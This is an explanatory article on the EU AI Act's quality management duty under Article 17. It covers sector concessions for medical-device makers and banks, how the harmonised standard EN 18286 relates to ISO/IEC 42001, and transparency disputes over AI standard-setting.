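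A firm's size is a reasonable guide to how much coordination it needs. Ten people in one office can agree on a release in a short meeting, whereas a company with five departments needs forms and sign-offs. But how much testing and monitoring a product needs depends on what it does and how many people it affects, not on the size of the firm. Article 17(2) allows for this by adjusting implementation to size while keeping the rigour fixed. Its weakness is that each firm decides for itself what counts as implementation and what counts as rigour, and for most Annex III systems nobody outside the firm checks that decision before sale.

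### Medical devices and other regulated products

EU law already requires makers of medical devices to have a QMS, which they commonly base on ISO 13485, the international standard for quality systems in their industry. Article 17(3) lets them add the AI Act's elements to this QMS instead of building a second one. In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which bring together national authorities, confirmed this in joint guidance on how the AI Act interacts with medical device law. The draft of EN 18286 also doesn't require a separate system.

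Take a company whose software marks possible tumours on chest scans. Its existing system already covers document control, suppliers, complaints and risks to patients. For the AI Act it might add:

- rules on how radiologists label the training scans and settle disagreements
- checks on whether the scans represent the patients in the hospitals that will use the software
- limits within which it may retrain the model without a new assessment
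- a review of risks to fundamental rights, such as a lower detection rate for women

The company can then use one set of procedures for document control and review the whole system in one management meeting. It must still cover all thirteen elements, so the saving comes from avoiding duplicate work. Article 73(10), however, limits the incidents it must report under the AI Act to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. It reports deaths and injuries under medical-device law.

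A company that merges the two systems must still have its AI quality system assessed, which BSI lists as a separate step for Annex I products. An ISO 13485 certificate alone would not cover the additions above.

The Omnibus may eventually reduce the duty itself. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt rules specifying where product law can limit particular duties in the AI Act, including Article 17. The deadline is 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk rules apply to these products. A duty can be limited only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and if the limitation doesn't lower the Act's overall level of protection. Medical-device law probably meets the first condition for document control or supplier checks. The case is harder to make for data management, where the AI Act also addresses discrimination.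 Annex III systems such as hiring software can't benefit unless they also fall under one of the product laws.

The Commission must also ask the European standards bodies to write standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. According to the EU's recitals, these standards should reduce duplicate testing, documentation and reporting, particularly for SMEs and start-ups. The Omnibus requires the Commission to make the request "without undue delay" but gives no date for the standards.

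### Banks and insurers

Financial institutions get a larger concession. EU financial law already requires them to have clear lines of responsibility, internal controls and procedures for managing risk. If they comply with those rules, Article 17(4) treats them as having met the QMS duty, except for risk management (g), post-market monitoring (h) and serious incidents (i). A bank can therefore rely on its compliance with governance rules for the other ten elements, whereas a medical-device maker has to build any missing elements into its existing system. The bank must still take harmonised standards into account, so EN 18286 is relevant even though the bank needn't adopt it.

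Points (g), (h) and (i) probably still apply to financial institutions because financial rules mainly protect the institution, its customers' money and the stability of the financial system. Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects many self-employed women. The loans it grants may all be repaid, so its ordinary risk reports could look excellent. Point (g) requires the bank to look for harm to the applicants, and point (h) requires it to keep looking after launch. Under point (i), it needs a procedure for telling the authorities if the system breaches the women's rights. The bank can combine much of this with its existing risk procedures, as Article 9(10) allows, provided it covers risks to applicants as well as to the bank.

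The concession is harder to justify for data management and testing, because lawmakers didn't write bank governance rules to cover tasks such as labelling training data. The bank's credit-scoring system must still meet the Act's requirements on data quality and accuracy, so the concession could leave gaps in the bank's written procedures but doesn't lower the standard the system must meet.

Whether Article 17(4) applies also depends on the provider, not on what the system does. As worded, it treats a CV-screening tool that a bank builds for its own recruitment the same way as the bank's credit model. A start-up that sells credit-scoring software to banks but isn't itself a financial institution under those governance rules needs the full QMS and can use only the reliefs for small firms.

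## Does following EN 18286 or ISO/IEC 42001 prove compliance?

Neither standard proves compliance on its own. EN 18286 comes closer, because the European standards bodies wrote it for Article 17 and the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for an organisation's AI management system, has a different purpose, and the Commission has ruled it unsuitable for meeting Article 17. A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 does have a head start on meeting the article's requirements.

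### How EN 18286 came about

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked them for standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act entered into force, and replaced that request in June 2025 to match the final law. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. The QMS standard had to cover every element of Article 17.

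Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents SMEs, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. European Commission officials observe the work of the committee, JTC 21, but have no vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. The Commission described this review in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

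The public enquiry on the QMS draft opened on 30 October 2025. The standards bodies approved the final text in June 2026 and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal.

The standard's publication in July had no legal effect by itself. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has checked it against the law and cited it in the Official Journal. After that, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction can exclude particular clauses from the presumption, so a provider should read the current Official Journal entry as well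 as the standard.

### What Annex ZA covers

A provider cannot assume that every clause of a cited standard counts towards the law. The presumption extends only as far as the table in Annex ZA. The Commission's request sets rules for this table:

- It must distinguish the clauses needed for legal compliance from the rest.
- It must list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part.
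- Where a definition differs from the Act's, it must state that the Act's definition prevails.
- A clause that merely refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements addressed there.

The draft leaves the method for risk management to another standard, prEN 18228. Under the last rule, its Annex ZA therefore covers point (g), risk management, only if the provider also meets Article 9. The hiring-software firm could follow every clause of EN 18286 and still fall short on point (g) because it never considered applicants with career breaks.

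prEN 18228 is still in preparation. By October 2026 the Official Journal cited no standard for any of the other nine subjects in the request, so the firm still has to show directly that its risk management meets Article 9 and its training data meet Article 10. EN 18286 tells it to have a data procedure, but a procedure can be complete while the data are poor.

The request, as adopted in June 2025, expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission could write common specifications to fill the gaps, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so. It was considering guidance instead, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

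### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

Under Article 40(1) of the Act, AI systems that conform to cited standards are presumed to meet "the requirements set out in Section 2", which are the essential requirements. Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. Taken literally, Article 40(1) therefore gives a provider no presumption of conformity for its QMS, however closely the QMS follows EN 18286.

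The Commission's own request has the same mismatch. The Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 in recital 4, but asks for standards on Article 17 as well in recital 10. The underlying difficulty is that lawmakers designed harmonised standards for products. The checklist the Commission uses to review them says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, so a standard about how a company organises its work can hardly satisfy it.

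Article 8 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation expressly extends the presumption of conformity to process requirements, including those on quality management systems. The AI Act contains no such wording. A court could treat the omission as deliberate, since lawmakers had the earlier regulation to draw on.

There are also good arguments for a presumption. Under Article 17(4), the concession for banks, banks must take account of the harmonised standards "referred to in Article 40", which suggests that such standards can deal with quality management. More recently, the European Union provided in the Omnibus for joint standards on the AI Act and product law, with a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in "Sections 2 and 3". The lawmakers evidently thought that a presumption could cover Section 3, but they added the words to Article 40(2) and left Article 40(1)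 unchanged.

The Commission also acted on the assumption that a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 when it assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could do so. Authorities will therefore probably accept that EN 18286 creates a presumption for the elements in its Annex ZA. But the literal wording of Article 40(1) is a serious counter-argument, and a court is unlikely to settle the matter soon because no provider has to comply before December 2027.

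For most providers, the presumption determines who has the burden of proof. If it applies, an authority that doubts the hiring firm's QMS needs evidence that it falls short of Article 17. Otherwise, the firm must show that its procedures satisfy the article. EN 18286 would still help, since the Commission checked it against the Act before citing it. For each of the thirteen elements, a careful provider would add a sentence or two to its compliance table explaining how the procedure meets the law itself.

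The request also required CEN and CENELEC to cover Article 11, on technical documentation, chiefly through the QMS standard. Article 11 is in Section 2, so if the published Annex ZA lists it, the presumption of conformity with Article 11 doesn't depend on the argument about Section 3.

Even an undisputed presumption can be disproved, and it does not remove duties elsewhere in the Act. For example, the October draft left out the two-day deadline for reporting a widespread infringement. If the published standard also omits it, a provider could follow the standard fully and still breach Article 73.

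### What ISO/IEC 42001 is for

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whether or not the AI is high-risk. The organisation sets its own objectives for AI, assesses the risks, chooses controls and reviews the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and the AI life cycle. The organisation may leave out any it considers unnecessary if it gives its reasons.

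In EN 18286, quality means meeting regulatory requirements. A hiring-software firm working under ISO/IEC 42001 might instead aim to cut the time recruiters spend on each vacancy and keep complaints below a certain level. The firm could meet both of these sensible objectives while its software unlawfully marked down older applicants.

The ISO standard and the AI Act also use "risk" differently. In the ISO standard, it means the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad and which the organisation judges against its own criteria. The Act uses it only for harm. For example, losing a large customer is a risk under the ISO definition but not under the Act's.

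The Commission called these differences in risk and overall objective "foundational" and ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. In its request to the standards bodies, it had already told them not to base harmonised standards on international ones unless those were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. Firms also cannot claim a presumption of conformity from ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands, because the Official Journal does not cite it for the Act. Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, in a brief for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, likewise say that harmonised standards have this effect only if they are published there.

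The Commission is right about the legal purpose, but its verdict can make the two systems sound further apart than they are. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess an AI system's impact on individuals and society. A firm that did this honestly would probably notice discrimination against older applicants. But the standard lacks the Act's fixed minimum. Under the standard, the firm decides how much discrimination it will tolerate, whereas under the Act it must meet the essential requirements.

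### Using a 42001 system as a starting point

A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can keep it. Annex D of CEN-CENELEC's October draft of EN 18286 covers the overlap between the two standards. The table compares the main contents of ISO/IEC 42001 with the Article 17 list and gives examples of what a provider would still have to add.

| Article 17 elements | What a 42001 system usually offers | What the provider must add |
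|---|---|---|
| Strategy and specifications (a, e) | AI policy and objectives | Conformity assessment route, rule on substantial modifications, method for each essential requirement |
| Design and testing (b, c, d) | Controls on requirements, verification and validation | Acceptance limits that reflect the Act, tests before every release |
| Data (f) | Controls on the origin, quality and preparation of data | Checks against Article 10, including for bias |
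| Risk (g) | Risk and impact assessments | A process that meets Article 9 |
| Monitoring and incidents (h, i) | Monitoring in operation, plan for telling users about incidents | Post-market monitoring plan, reports to authorities within the Act's deadlines |
| Communication, records, resources and accountability (j to m) | Document control, supplier checks, defined roles | Contacts with authorities, technical file, retention for ten years |

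Document control, in the bottom row, needs the least new work, since the same procedure for approving and updating documents serves either standard. Risk management needs more care. The firm can keep its register and meetings, but it has to check each entry for who outside the company could be harmed. For example, an entry that reads "bias: reputational damage, medium" needs to be rewritten to describe the harm to applicants who would lose interviews.

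ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, unlike the October draft of EN 18286, and a firm that moves to EN 18286 should keep doing them. Starting with the ISO standard also makes sense for a company that sells worldwide and whose customers ask for a certificate. A small provider with one high-risk product and no existing management system would save time by starting with EN 18286, because it would otherwise build a system for its own objectives and then rebuild much of it for the Act.

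### What a certificate shows

A private certification body audits a company's management system before issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year. Buyers should read the scope stated on the certificate, because a software company could certify the team that runs its customer-service chatbot and leave out the team that builds its hiring tool.

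| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An auditor found that the management system met the ISO standard within the stated scope | Whether the QMS meets Article 17, and whether the product meets the essential requirements |
| A provider's own statement that it follows EN 18286 | The provider accepts responsibility for that claim | Whether staff follow the procedures, whether risk management meets Article 9, and whether the product meets the essential requirements |
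| A private certificate against EN 18286 | An outside auditor agreed that the QMS met the standard | The same questions about Article 9 and the product, unless the auditor examined them too |
| A notified body's approval of the QMS under Annex VII | The notified body decided that the QMS satisfies Article 17 | Whether each product meets the essential requirements, which the notified body assesses separately |

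An employer choosing hiring software might reasonably prefer a vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to one with no management system. The certificate is evidence that the vendor assigns responsibilities, keeps records and lets an outsider look at them. But it includes no figures on how the software ranks women or older applicants, so the employer should ask for the test results.

CEN-CENELEC promotes EN 18286 as a "clearer route to demonstrate conformity with the AI Act, especially Article 17". This is fair for the QMS duty, but it would mislead a provider who thought it also covered the product, because most of the standards for the product are still missing.

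### Objections to making law through standards

Private organisations wrote EN 18286, which affects how authorities will judge thousands of decisions about people's jobs, loans and benefits. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees AI standards. The complaint and the replies cover three long-standing objections to harmonised standards.

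One problem is that people must pay to read rules with legal effect. iTeh Standards, for example, provides the full text of EN 18286 only after purchase (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In March 2024, however, in a case two non-profit organisations brought against the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but it considers them part of EU law only once they are cited. EN 18286 has met that condition since 14 October 2026.

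A small provider should therefore be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission instead of buying it. This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Providers and campaigners couldn't use the ruling to get the final text between July and October. They also can't use it to request ISO/IEC 42001 on the basis of the AI Act, because the Official Journal doesn't cite that standard under the Act.

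Corporate Europe Observatory told the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise from industry and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

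That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the membership and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to write the drafts. "Independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients, which is why the complaint asked that consultants disclose whom they represent.

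There is better evidence that other groups had a real part in EN 18286. Besides the small-business association that leads the working group, the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed experts from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 a year to the European trade union confederation ETUC for their work on standards of all kinds. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

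The complaint proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to ban people with a conflict of interest, but a weak one for keeping their employers secret, because publishing a list of experts and their affiliations would exclude nobody.

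The third objection is secrecy. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which JTC 21's inclusiveness group set up to inform outsiders, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

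CEN and CENELEC point out that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They also say they have published more about the AI standards than is usual, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is a real opportunity to comment, and it is the reason the October draft is public, but it comes after the committee has settled the structure and most of the compromises.

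The European Commission has changed how it describes its role. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC write or how they work (European Commission, 2025). A year later it acknowledged a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and said that the complaint had quoted the earlier letter incompletely. It maintained that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

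The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness.

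In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she stressed that measures so important to carrying out EU law need transparent procedures, and she made a series of suggestions to the Commission. Her office announced the decision on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

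The Ombudsman cannot enforce her suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit, so any change depends on the Commission. A change would come too late to affect the drafting of EN 18286, but it could still make JTC 21's work more open on the standards it has not finished, including those on risk management and bias.
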